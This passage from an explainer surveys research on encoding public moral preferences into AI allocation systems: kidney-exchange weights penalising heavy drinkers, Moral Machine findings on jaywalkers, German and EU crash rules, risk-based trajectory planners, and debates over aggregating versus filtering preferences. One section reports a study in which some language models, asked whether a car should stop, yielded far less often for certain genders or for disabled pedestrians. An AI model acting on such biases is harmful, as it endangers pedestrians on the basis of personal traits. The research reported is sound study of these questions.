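The researchers tested their program on a simulated exchange. Where data allowed, the simulated patients and donors resembled those in the US exchange. Each simulated day, some pairs joined the pool and some left, and the program matched as many of the rest as it could. Half of the matches then fell through, as many real matches do when a medical problem appears late or a surgeon rejects the organ. The researchers ran five simulated years 20 times with the standard program, which treats all patients alike, and 20 times with the new one.

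Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard program matched each of the eight kinds of patient at about that rate. The new one matched healthy, light-drinking 30-year-olds nearly twice as often as heavy-drinking 70-year-olds with cancer. Since the total hardly changed, more transplants for some patients meant fewer for others. Ties must therefore be common enough for the tie-breaking rule to greatly affect some patients' chances.

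The losses fell mainly on patients who were already hard to match. People with blood type O can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Freedman and colleagues call pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor *underdemanded*. Among these pairs, the new program matched high-scoring patients much more often than the standard program did, and low-scoring patients much less often. Both programs matched patients in all other pairs at about the same high rates.

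The penalty for heavy drinking depends on blood type. A heavy drinker in an easily matched patient-donor pair loses almost nothing, while an equally heavy drinker in a hard-to-match pair could lose much of their chance of a transplant. Nobody is responsible for their blood type, so someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices has no reason to want this pattern. The survey respondents could not have approved or rejected it, because they saw only two patients at a time. Finding out whether people approve would require *outcome-level elicitation*, or asking them what overall results an allocation system should achieve.

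The researchers also tried replacing the scores with numbers that kept the same order but were almost equal, running from 1 for the top patient down to 0.993 for the bottom one. This can change which matching wins a tie. For example, one matching might include the patients at the very top and bottom of the table, and another those in second and third place. The first wins by 1.003 to 0.339 with the original scores, but the second wins by 1.997 to 1.993 with the nearly equal numbers. In the simulation, though, the two versions matched each kind of patient at almost the same rates.

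Shrinking the penalty for drinking would therefore do little to reduce its effect. To keep heavy drinkers from losing ties because they drink, a designer would have to remove drinking from the scores entirely.

### What the researchers would not claim

Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not represent the general population, and two ages and two levels of drinking are too few to describe real patients. Respondents also had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers to help set any real weights, though they doubt that medical training makes someone a better judge of questions such as how much a patient's dependants should count. They take no position on whether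 the simulated results support or weaken the case for such a system.

The simulation compared the new weights with no weights at all, but real exchanges already use weights set by committees, so the change for patients could be larger or smaller. The survey asked about a waiting list, where one kidney goes to one of two patients. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor who gives a kidney to somebody else, and some respondents might have been less willing to put a heavy drinker last if they had known this.

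### Later work

Freedman herself soon objected that a single set of scores leaves out the respondents who disagreed with the majority. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), she used the same survey data to estimate how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, her revised program randomly draws a set of weights from that range and uses it to value the possible recipients of that pair's kidney. Most of the sets it draws count against heavy drinkers, but a few do not.

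The revised program still matched about 62% of pairs, and the differences between kinds of patient were smaller than with the single set of scores. Freedman also measured where each recipient stood in the ranking implied by the weights drawn for that transplant, from 1 for the favourite to 8 for the least favoured. The median across runs was 3.24 for the revised program, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 for equal treatment. This comparison somewhat favours the revised program, which chose recipients using the same random draws that she then used to evaluate all three. The smaller differences between kinds of patient are better evidence that the method gives minority views some influence, because they don't depend on that measure.

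Another problem is that the 289 respondents had to choose somebody. In *Indecision Modeling*, a paper from largely the same research group, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants flip a coin. Across 15 kidney choices, the 62 people with that option used it for 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%. One choice was between two patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Freedman and colleagues used a much larger difference in drinking, so a coin would probably have been less popular in their survey.

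Other researchers have questioned whether a single survey can capture people's views. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gave people the same kidney choices repeatedly over two weeks and found that they changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found changes of 6–20% in a larger group of 404 people.

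People's reasoning may also be too complicated for a simple score. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Half used thresholds or other rules that don't treat each extra unit of an attribute alike. Someone might ignore a patient's drinking up to two drinks a day and count it heavily after that. A formula that deducts the same number of points for every drink would misrepresent this person's judgment. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

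Dickerson and colleagues have since used the eight patients to test language models, comparing the models with the original 289 respondents. Other AI research on organ allocation addresses practical problems that don't require a view about who deserves a kidney. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), for example, uses US records from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025 to predict whether a kidney from a deceased donor will be accepted within the first 100 places in the order of offers.

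## Jaywalkers in the Moral Machine experiment and in ethics guidelines for self-driving cars

A self-driving car whose brakes fail has only a second or two to respond, far less time than a kidney exchange has to search for the best set of swaps. Its designers must therefore decide in advance how it should treat the people in its path. Some of them may be *jaywalkers*, people who are crossing illegally, for example against a red light. Many people would rather the car hit a jaywalker than a pedestrian who waited for the green light. This is the nearest equivalent on the road to giving smokers lower priority, because in both cases people count someone's own conduct against them when not everyone can be saved.

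### Two outcomes and nine attributes

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw drawings of a car whose brakes had failed. Staying on course would kill one group of up to five characters, swerving would kill another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

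Each session had 13 of these scenarios. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six attributes twice each: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. In every scenario, the website also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Pedestrians crossed legally on a green signal and illegally on a red one, but many scenarios had no signal.

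To compare the nine attributes, the researchers calculated the *average marginal component effect* of each. This is the difference that an attribute makes to the chance that people spare a group, averaged over all the other ways in which the scenarios vary. For lawfulness, they used only scenarios with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and the other on red:

effect of lawfulness = P(spare the group on green) − P(spare the group on red)

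In the published chart, the probability of sparing the lawful group is roughly 0.35 higher than the probability of sparing the jaywalkers. Visitors always spared exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1. This means that visitors spared the lawful group about 67.5% of the time and the jaywalkers about 32.5%.

Lawfulness ranked fourth of the nine attributes. People more strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old (an effect of 0.49). Social status ranked just below lawfulness, and the weakest preference, with an effect of 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course.

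This ranking probably understates how much people care about lawfulness. When visitors chose between an old group and a young one, the groups were the same size and had the same mix of men and women. But a group crossing on green and a group crossing on red almost always differed in something else too, because each scenario also tested one of the six main attributes. In some scenarios, for example, people crossed on red and dogs on green. Suppose a sixth of the scenarios set people against pets, and everyone saved the people whatever the signal showed. Lawfulness would have no effect in that sixth, so an average of 0.35 would imply an effect of 0.42 in the rest. Awad and colleagues expect that adding scenarios between two groups of the same kind would increase the measured effect of lawfulness and halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status.

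The visitors were not a representative sample, since most were men, most had gone to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population on age, sex, income and education, the strongest preferences, including the one for lawful pedestrians, changed little and stayed in the same order.

### Harsher answers where institutions are stronger

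The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern, which differed considerably in their preferences about age, sex and status but favoured lawful pedestrians to about the same extent. Individual countries varied more, and people in richer countries and those with stronger legal institutions tended to be harder on jaywalkers. The preference for lawful pedestrians had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the rule of law across 122 countries, and of 0.34 with income per head across 110. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship, so both measures predict a country's answers only loosely.

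Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished. This could affect their judgments of responsibility. Someone who crosses on red is not being unusually careless if almost everyone there does it, perhaps because drivers ignore the lights too. People in countries with strong institutions may also want to defend rules they rely on, whoever is at fault. Answers about smokers follow a different pattern, since support for treating the non-smoker first was highest in the Philippines, which is much poorer than the Netherlands or Australia.

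A carmaker that averaged answers from around the world would penalise jaywalkers more than people in some countries want and less than people in others want. If it set the penalty separately for each country, its cars would treat the same act differently in different countries.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let participants choose to treat the two groups equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had made participants appear prejudiced. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about eight attributes, including lawfulness, one at a time. Some participants had to say which group a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

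When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants would save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for lawfulness and every other attribute except the number of lives.

The result for lawfulness held up less well than the others. In a second experiment, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of 843 Americans, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status, but 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third experiment, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives to one that also considered features such as age and gender. Because they were choosing between sets of attributes, their answers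 provide little evidence of their views on jaywalkers.

In a reply published with the criticism, Awad and colleagues focus on how the options were worded. In the first experiment, both unequal options mentioned killing but the equal option did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as accurately. When the equal option also mentioned killing, support for it fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

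The reply also reports unpublished Moral Machine data that are more informative about lawfulness than either side's experiments. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most settings for lawfulness clearly favored the lawful pedestrian. Social status had mattered almost as much as lawfulness in the crash scenarios, but its most common setting was the midpoint. The website started each slider at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting, but the pattern was the same among people who had moved the slider in question.

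Many people therefore keep a preference for lawful pedestrians when they could give it up, but not a preference for executives over homeless people. It is less clear that they are a majority, because the slider responses come from self-selected visitors, 53.1% is a narrow majority in an online panel, and respondents in the more representative American and British samples most often chose equal treatment. Whether a survey offers the option of equal treatment may also explain why fewer people penalise smokers in some surveys about illness than in others.

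### What the German and European rules allow

In 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules, the first official guidelines on how self-driving cars should act in a dilemma. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 covers accidents that the car cannot avoid, and it has several parts:

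- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on using age is a clear example of filtering, because the preference for sparing the young is one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion on age, but they warn of a backlash when a car kills a child in a dilemma. Whether the Commission also filtered out the preference against jaywalkers depends on whether crossing on red is a personal feature or conduct.

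Jaywalking has little in common with the Commission's examples of personal features, which are all lasting characteristics. A person is a jaywalker only while crossing, and most adults can avoid it by waiting. A car can identify a jaywalker from the person's position and the signal, without any information about who they are. In the ordinary sense of the words, crossing on red is conduct, so the ban on personal features does not cover it.

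A car that penalised pedestrians for crossing against the signal would often penalise them indirectly for their age or their physical or mental constitution. A six-year-old may run into the road because young children often do, someone with dementia may not understand the signal, and a blind person may not know that it has changed. A designer could exempt children, but the car would then have to distinguish between potential victims by age, which the rule prohibits. The car may be able to comply fully only if it ignores whether a pedestrian crossed against the signal.

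Even if crossing on red counts as conduct, rule 9 does not clearly allow a penalty for it. The ban on offsetting victims has no exception for victims at fault. The best support for a penalty is the sentence about people not involved in creating the risk, which Awad and colleagues treat as relevant to jaywalkers. On this reading, a jaywalker has helped create the danger, so the car must not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save the jaywalker. But the passengers helped create the danger too, by choosing to travel in the car. The sentence also protects only people who are not involved, and it gives no permission to sacrifice a jaywalker for a pedestrian crossing on green, who is also taking part in traffic.

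Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made part of rule 9 binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal characteristics. The European Commission's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a very similar ban. In such a case, these laws prohibit giving someone lower priority for crossing on red if that counts as a personal characteristic, but their wording doesn't settle whether a car may do so if it counts as conduct.

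An expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by the Moral Machine researcher Jean-François Bonnefon, took a different approach in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. It thought the car's behaviour in such a crash could be ethical if it followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, and if that distribution aimed to improve safety and equality between categories of road user. It also said that cars may need to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users.

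On this approach, a penalty for jaywalkers is hard to justify. It is discrimination if crossing on red counts as a personal feature, and even if crossing on red counts as conduct, the penalty shifts risk onto pedestrians, who are among the people the group most wanted to protect.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead. It calls for safety principles under which self-driving cars would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and in 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what those principles should contain. A careful driver brakes for a pedestrian who shouldn't be in the road, so in ordinary driving this standard rules out giving jaywalkers lower priority. It gives less guidance about crashes in which a death is unavoidable.

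The law on crossing the road varies as well. In Great Britain, pedestrians can legally cross on red, and New York City legalised this in 2025. A car that gave lower priority to people crossing illegally would have had to treat them differently in New York once the law changed, although stepping in front of traffic was as dangerous as before. A designer who cares about responsibility should therefore consider who created the danger rather than who broke the law.

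### Dividing risk before a crash

Engineers have begun to turn the European approach into software. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp describe a planner that divides risk among everyone on the road. A planner repeatedly generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and predicts where other people will be. For each path, it estimates the risk to each person:

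risk = probability of a collision × severity of the harm

The planner then combines the risks into a score for each path and picks a path with a low score. Geisslinger and his co-authors use five principles to do this. The planner should keep total risk low, protect whoever is in the most danger, treat people equally, take responsibility into account, and avoid exposing anyone to more than a maximum acceptable risk. Because of the responsibility term, a risk adds less to the score if the person exposed to it brought it about themselves.

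This simplified example uses invented numbers. A pedestrian steps into the road on a red light. The car can either brake in its lane or brake and steer towards a cyclist riding lawfully in the next lane. Severity runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death).

| Path | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with pedestrian's risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
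| Brake and steer | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

If the designer weights all risks equally, the car steers. If the designer halves the weight of the pedestrian's risk because the pedestrian caused the danger, the car stays in its lane. This makes the pedestrian's risk five times as high as it would be if the car steered, and raises the total unweighted risk from 0.028 to 0.040. The car switches from steering to staying in its lane once the pedestrian's weight falls below 0.625.

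The other principles can cancel this effect. Suppose the planner protects the person in most danger by adding the largest individual risk to the discounted total. Braking in lane then scores 0.020 + 0.040 = 0.060 and steering scores 0.024 + 0.020 = 0.044, so the car steers. It would steer however small the pedestrian's weight was, as long as it was above zero. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.03 would also rule out braking in lane. We can therefore infer little about how a planner treats jaywalkers from the presence of a responsibility term unless we know the rest of the formula.

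Giving less weight to a rule-breaker's risk is milder than choosing whom to hit. In the Moral Machine, one group is certain to die, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the car must kill one of two people who are otherwise alike, giving the rule-breaker even slightly less weight decides who dies, just as the smallest difference in weight decided between two kidney patients with equal gains. When the risks are small and uneven, giving the rule-breaker slightly less weight often doesn't change what the car does, so it still brakes for the jaywalker, who usually gets across unharmed.

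Over many encounters, though, the discount still determines who gets hurt. In 1,000 cases like the one in the table, braking in lane would lead to about 100 collisions, all with pedestrians, while steering would lead to about 20 with pedestrians and 40 with cyclists. A company that applied the discount to a whole fleet would know it was accepting 80 more injured jaywalkers to spare 40 cyclists who had done nothing wrong, even though it couldn't know who any of them would be.

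### The objection from human rights

Everyone has the same right to life, and nobody loses it by crossing on red. Bigman and Gray cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to support treating people equally regardless of demographic features, and opponents of giving jaywalkers lower priority extend the principle to minor wrongdoing. The usual fine for crossing on red in Germany is €5. If a car killed someone because they crossed on red, that person would receive a penalty no court could impose, without a hearing and on the evidence of the car's sensors.

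Defenders of the penalty reply that the car isn't punishing anyone. They say the danger has to fall on somebody, and the pedestrian on green has a right to life too. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen makes an argument of this kind, that people can be liable to bear more of a risk if they voluntarily and foreseeably helped to create it and had reasonable alternatives. He applies this mainly to the car's users. He concludes that choosing to travel in a self-driving car usually makes a person liable to some degree, so other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to the people inside it.

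The reply is convincing for some crashes but weak for others. If a jaywalker steps in front of the car, and the car could save them only by swerving into a pedestrian crossing on green, staying on course leaves the danger with the person who walked into it. It would be hard to explain to the other pedestrian's family why the car should have swerved. The reply is weaker if the pedestrian on green is straight ahead and the jaywalker is in the other lane. To save the lawful pedestrian, the car must turn towards the jaywalker, whom it would otherwise have missed, and kill them. The jaywalker took the risk of meeting ordinary traffic in that lane, but the emergency arose because the car's brakes failed.

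The Moral Machine's figure of 0.35 is an average over both kinds of crash, so a designer can't learn from it how many people would accept a penalty in the second kind, where the case for one is much weaker.

### Language models and pedestrians

Researchers are testing language models as decision-makers in self-driving cars, so a model's own view of jaywalkers could eventually matter on the road. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to each of 75 model configurations. Takemoto calculated the nine effects for every model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

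D = √ Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²

Here mₖ is the model's effect for attribute k and hₖ is the human effect. Larger models were closer to people, with the distance falling by about 21% on average for each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

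D combines nine attributes, so models with the same score can treat jaywalkers quite differently. A model that gave lawfulness no weight and matched people on everything else would have a distance of about 0.35. So would a model that was off by about 0.12 on each of the nine attributes, and it might be even harder on jaywalkers than people are. We therefore can't infer from D alone that larger models share people's preference for lawful pedestrians more reliably than smaller ones do.

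A model's distance from public opinion also doesn't measure whether it complies with the rules. A model that ignored age, as the German guidelines require, and otherwise copied the public would have a distance of 0.49, making it worse aligned by this measure than the model that ignored red lights.

Self-driving cars must decide whether to stop for a pedestrian far more often than they must choose between two victims. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested the decision to stop with 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added personal details about the pedestrian and asked four language models whether the car should stop. They did not vary whether the crossing was legal, so fault doesn't explain the differences below.

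| Model | How often it chose to stop |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% when the scene gave no gender, 61% for a woman, 10% for a paralysed person |
| Llama-3.1 | 95% for a paralysed person, at least 99.6% for every other description of disability or its absence |
| Mistral | 98% for a woman, 97% for a man, lower for some descriptions of disability and age |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always, with differences of about half a percentage point between some religions |

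Apart from GPT-4o, these are small models that a car could run on its own hardware. The team also tested models that work from photographs. Even when such a model had judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop, it chose to stop in a median of only 1% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. Such basic failures would endanger pedestrians far more often than any difference in how the models treat jaywalkers.

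The results also suggest that it might be hard to penalize people for their conduct without also penalizing them for personal features. A carmaker could instruct a model to base its decisions only on who caused the danger, but a model that stops less often for some people may also be more likely to classify them as at fault.

### How jaywalking differs from illness

A jaywalker's conduct is easier to connect to the danger than a smoker's is to lung cancer. The car's sensors can detect the signal and the pedestrian at once, whereas lung cancer may follow decades of smoking, and a doctor usually can't prove that a particular patient would have stayed healthy if they hadn't smoked. Prognosis also matters less on the road. Someone crossing on red has as much to lose as an otherwise similar person crossing on green, so a preference for the lawful pedestrian can't come from a belief that saving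 the jaywalker would do less good. It could still come from dislike of rule-breakers or a wish to deter them.

But a car can't easily find out why someone is in the road. The person might be an adult running for a bus, a tourist who misreads an unfamiliar signal, or a small child. These people differ in what they knew about the danger, much as Hosseini and colleagues' kidney patients did. The Moral Machine showed visitors the colour of the signal but never the reason for crossing. A transplant committee can ask a patient about their past, take advice and reconsider, while a car has to act on what it detects in the last second or two.

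The penalty for jaywalkers is also far more severe. A patient who is passed over for a kidney can often stay on dialysis and wait for another, but the jaywalker in the Moral Machine dies at once for a single act. Someone could reasonably want heavy drinkers to wait longer for a transplant and still reject any penalty for jaywalkers. It is also coherent to penalize jaywalkers but not heavy drinkers, because a heavy drinker may be addicted, while most adults who cross on red could have waited.

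## The case for keeping the preferences because they are the public's

Hospitals and transplant networks act for the public, often using public money and, for transplants, donated organs. An AI system that helps them choose between patients is also used on the public's behalf, so on one view it should reflect the public's values, including those its designers dislike. Someone can hold this view and still think that heavy drinkers should get kidneys on the same terms as everyone else, much as a civil servant can carry out a law they voted against.

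The argument has five premises:

1. Who should get a scarce treatment is a moral question, and reasonable people who know the facts still disagree about it.
2. Knowing how to build an AI system gives a designer no special authority on that question.
3. Many people think that responsibility for an illness should affect priority, and this is one of the reasonable answers.
4. A designer who removes this answer before aggregation replaces the public's judgment with their own.
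5. In a system that acts for the public, nobody without special authority should do that.

It follows that the designer should leave the preference in.

Opponents mostly dispute the third premise. They accept that many people hold the view but deny that an AI system can reasonably act on it, and they have theories about which preferences should not count. Defenders can reply that the view doesn't look like simple bigotry. In a survey reported by Texas A&M (2025), people gave the least support to a transplant candidate with alcohol use disorder and the most to one with black lung disease, but the candidates' race or ethnicity made no difference.

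This argument supports keeping whatever preferences the public holds, and those may not include a penalty for people responsible for their illness. In most of the 28 countries where people answered the heart surgery question, a designer who followed the majority would have the system ignore whether a patient smokes.

### Legitimacy, openness and regress

Suppose a designer deletes patients' drinking habits from a hospital's data, and the program then gives a kidney to a heavy drinker instead of a light drinker who would otherwise have got it. Most people in the country would have chosen the light drinker, but a software team that nobody elected decided otherwise. If the rule had come from a public process, the light drinker would at least have had the same say in it as everyone else.

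In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) calls the argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them the procedural justification for building AI on society's combined views. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Yudkowsky comes close to this position but doesn't quite hold it, because he wanted an AI to act on what people would want if they could think far better than they do now. They might then no longer want to give drinkers lower priority.

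The argument about legitimacy becomes stronger if we reverse the case. If the public wanted smokers treated equally, but a designer penalized them because he thought they deserved lower priority, most opponents of the penalty would be outraged, and many would say it wasn't the designer's decision to make. If that objection is good, it also applies to a designer who removes a penalty the public wants. Opponents need another reason why removing a penalty is different from adding one, such as a right to equal treatment.

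Filtering can also hide a moral choice inside a technical step. Deleting the column on drinking history leaves no published weight for people to dispute, and the engineer may have recorded the deletion as data cleaning. If the company advertises the system as "based on the public's values", it misleads people who hold the deleted view. A legislature that banned the use of drinking history would also override these people, but they would know about the ban and could campaign against it.

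Filtering preferences also leads to a regress, because someone has to choose the standard for which ones are acceptable. If the designer chooses it, the original complaint still applies. If a panel of ethicists chooses it, someone has to choose the panel. If the public chooses it, people who dislike drinkers may pick a standard that allows that dislike to count, and a designer who corrects that choice is filtering again.

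Baum describes a similar problem in democracies, "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He also considers excluding antisocial people from an AI system's electorate, but points out that somebody would have to define "antisocial", and ideas about mental illness have changed dramatically over time. A designer who is confident today that blaming drinkers is a prejudice could be wrong too.

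### Who holds the view, and how far they go

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) offers the most developed proposal. Ethicists have not agreed on principles that a machine could follow, so the paper proposes aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas instead. Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, an average of about 14 each.

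"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" estimated how much weight each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website gave to 23 features, including whether pedestrians were crossing legally. It then averaged the weights across all the visitors, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million separate models. The car would score each option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. To see how much the averaging distorted the result, the paper compared it with a vote among models of individual visitors drawn at random. The two methods picked the same option 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

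This system would inherit the preference against jaywalkers, since legality is one of its features. But Noothigattu and his co-authors limit the vote's role. The car consults it only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled what to do. They also hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever the principles leave open, and they ask whether gender and profession should determine who lives. So they defend using the public's view as the default, but would accept some filters on it.

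*Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation* (O'Dell and colleagues, 2019) proposes building public preferences into the MELD score, which sets the priority of patients with end-stage liver disease. Its surveys found little support for relying only on a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list. Respondents strongly favoured getting the best results from transplants, keeping organs local, considering cost, and putting US citizens or residents first.

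None of those four preferences is about responsibility for illness, so the proposal supports the general position without endorsing a penalty for drinkers. Anyone who would keep a penalty for drinkers *because it is the public's* must also be willing to keep the last of the four, a preference for citizens. If they would drop that preference, they have some other reason for keeping the penalty, probably that they think it fair.

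O'Dell and colleagues base their argument partly on transplantation's dependence on the public for money and organs. The strength of this practical argument depends on how people would behave if their preferences were ignored. Someone who prefers that livers go to non-drinkers could still sign up as a donor under a system that ignores drinking.

Others give the public a smaller role. In early 2023, the body that runs the US transplant system invited anyone to compare priorities for liver allocation, and OPTN (2023) presents the results as input for its liver committee. *Setting organ allocation priorities*, by Johri and Ubel (2003), discusses four focus groups in Derby, England, where 22 people considered whether personal responsibility, age, prognosis and other factors should affect who gets a liver. The participants reached no firm conclusions, but they were mostly flexible and thoughtful,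 apart from a few appeals to what was "obvious" or "natural". Their thoughtfulness is a reason to consult the public, but the groups produced no definite preference for a designer to copy.

### Survey answers are not moral facts

Even if 80% of people would pass over a heavy drinker, doing so may still be wrong. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, makes this objection to testing machines against human answers to dilemmas. The Moral Machine began as a description of what people prefer, and three of its researchers then helped to propose using the data to make decisions. A car that scores well against such data agrees, on average, with the people who answered, and LaCroix worries that companies will call it ethical on that basis.

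A defender can accept all of this. An election entitles the winners to set the tax rate, even though it doesn't establish what the rate should be. Similarly, the five premises are about who has the authority to decide, and they don't require the public to be right. LaCroix considers the view that there are no moral facts and that social acceptability is the best available target. He agrees that the survey data would then be the right tool, but objects that researchers often present their results as more than a measure of social acceptability. Researchers could answer that objection by describing the system accurately.

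The objection is stronger against a different defence of keeping the preferences, that crowds are wise. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the suggestion that combining many people's views cancels out individuals' odd moral mistakes, and they expect it to cancel much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors too. But combining views cancels only random mistakes, not shared ones. If most respondents overestimate how easily a person with an addiction can stop drinking, a million more respondents will only make the estimate of their mistaken view more precise. Baum adds that anyone who says the crowd gives *better* answers needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. The case for keeping the preferences is therefore safer if it rests on legitimacy alone.

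Choosing better-informed voters could reduce shared mistakes. Several of the same researchers worked with a Pittsburgh charity on a system for distributing donated food, whose voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many judged up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. But a designer who replaces the general public with informed stakeholders changes whose values the system reflects.

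### Majorities can wrong the people they judge

Smokers and heavy drinkers are minorities in most places, so a vote on their priority would mostly be other people deciding how much their health should count. They can vote too, but one vote among millions is little comfort to a patient who misses out on a donor kidney because of the result.

Averaging can make things worse for people who disagree with the majority. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the method that Noothigattu and colleagues used, in a simplified population of two groups whose members all agree among themselves. They represent each group's values as an arrow, whose direction shows how much the group cares about each feature, and the system follows the average of the arrows. If the minority is a share α of the population and φ is the angle between the arrows, the share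 of disputed cases that the minority wins works out as

(1/φ) × arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)]

A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the two groups disagree about half of all cases (φ = 90°), but only about 13% when they disagree about five-sixths of cases (φ = 150°). Its influence therefore shrinks as its views diverge from the majority's. If both groups misreport their values to get their way, the majority wins every dispute whenever their strategies settle into a stable pattern.

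A defender could switch to a *random dictatorship*, in which the system picks one person at random for each decision and follows that person's view. A 30% minority would then get its way in about 30% of disputes, but two patients with identical records could get different answers by luck. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise people's total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and they test the method on kidney choices among other data. However, they measure harm by how far the system's decisions go against a participant's own preferences, so the limit would protect heavy drinkers' influence over the rule, not necessarily their chance of getting a kidney.

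The people outvoted on this question are often not the patients who would lose priority. A non-smoker who wants equal treatment can be outvoted without losing their place in the queue, while about a quarter of smokers would put non-smokers ahead of smokers for heart surgery. Fairer voting helps people who are outvoted, but patients need a limit on what a majority may do to them, however fairly it votes. Democracies provide such limits through constitutions and laws against discrimination.

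Defenders can accept legal limits without giving up their position, because legislatures and courts, not designers, set those limits. This is a good reply where the law is clear, but where it isn't, patients have only the vote to protect them. The case for deferring to a majority also gets weaker as the penalty gets more severe. When a rule lets drinking decide who dies, it is hard to justify it to a heavy drinker by citing majority support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace aggregated preferences with standards that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed to, and heavy drinkers would have little reason to agree to such a rule.

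### Every survey already filters

No survey simply collects a view that the public already holds, so the premises are wrong to assume that a designer can either pass on that view or interfere with it. Baum identifies three decisions that a designer has to make before collecting any data: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. The designer can't leave these decisions to the public or the AI without first deciding how the public or the AI will make them.

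Each decision in designing a study can change the result. The Portuguese respondents' answers depended on the wording, and in the kidney study researchers chose drinking to stand for all controllable behaviour.

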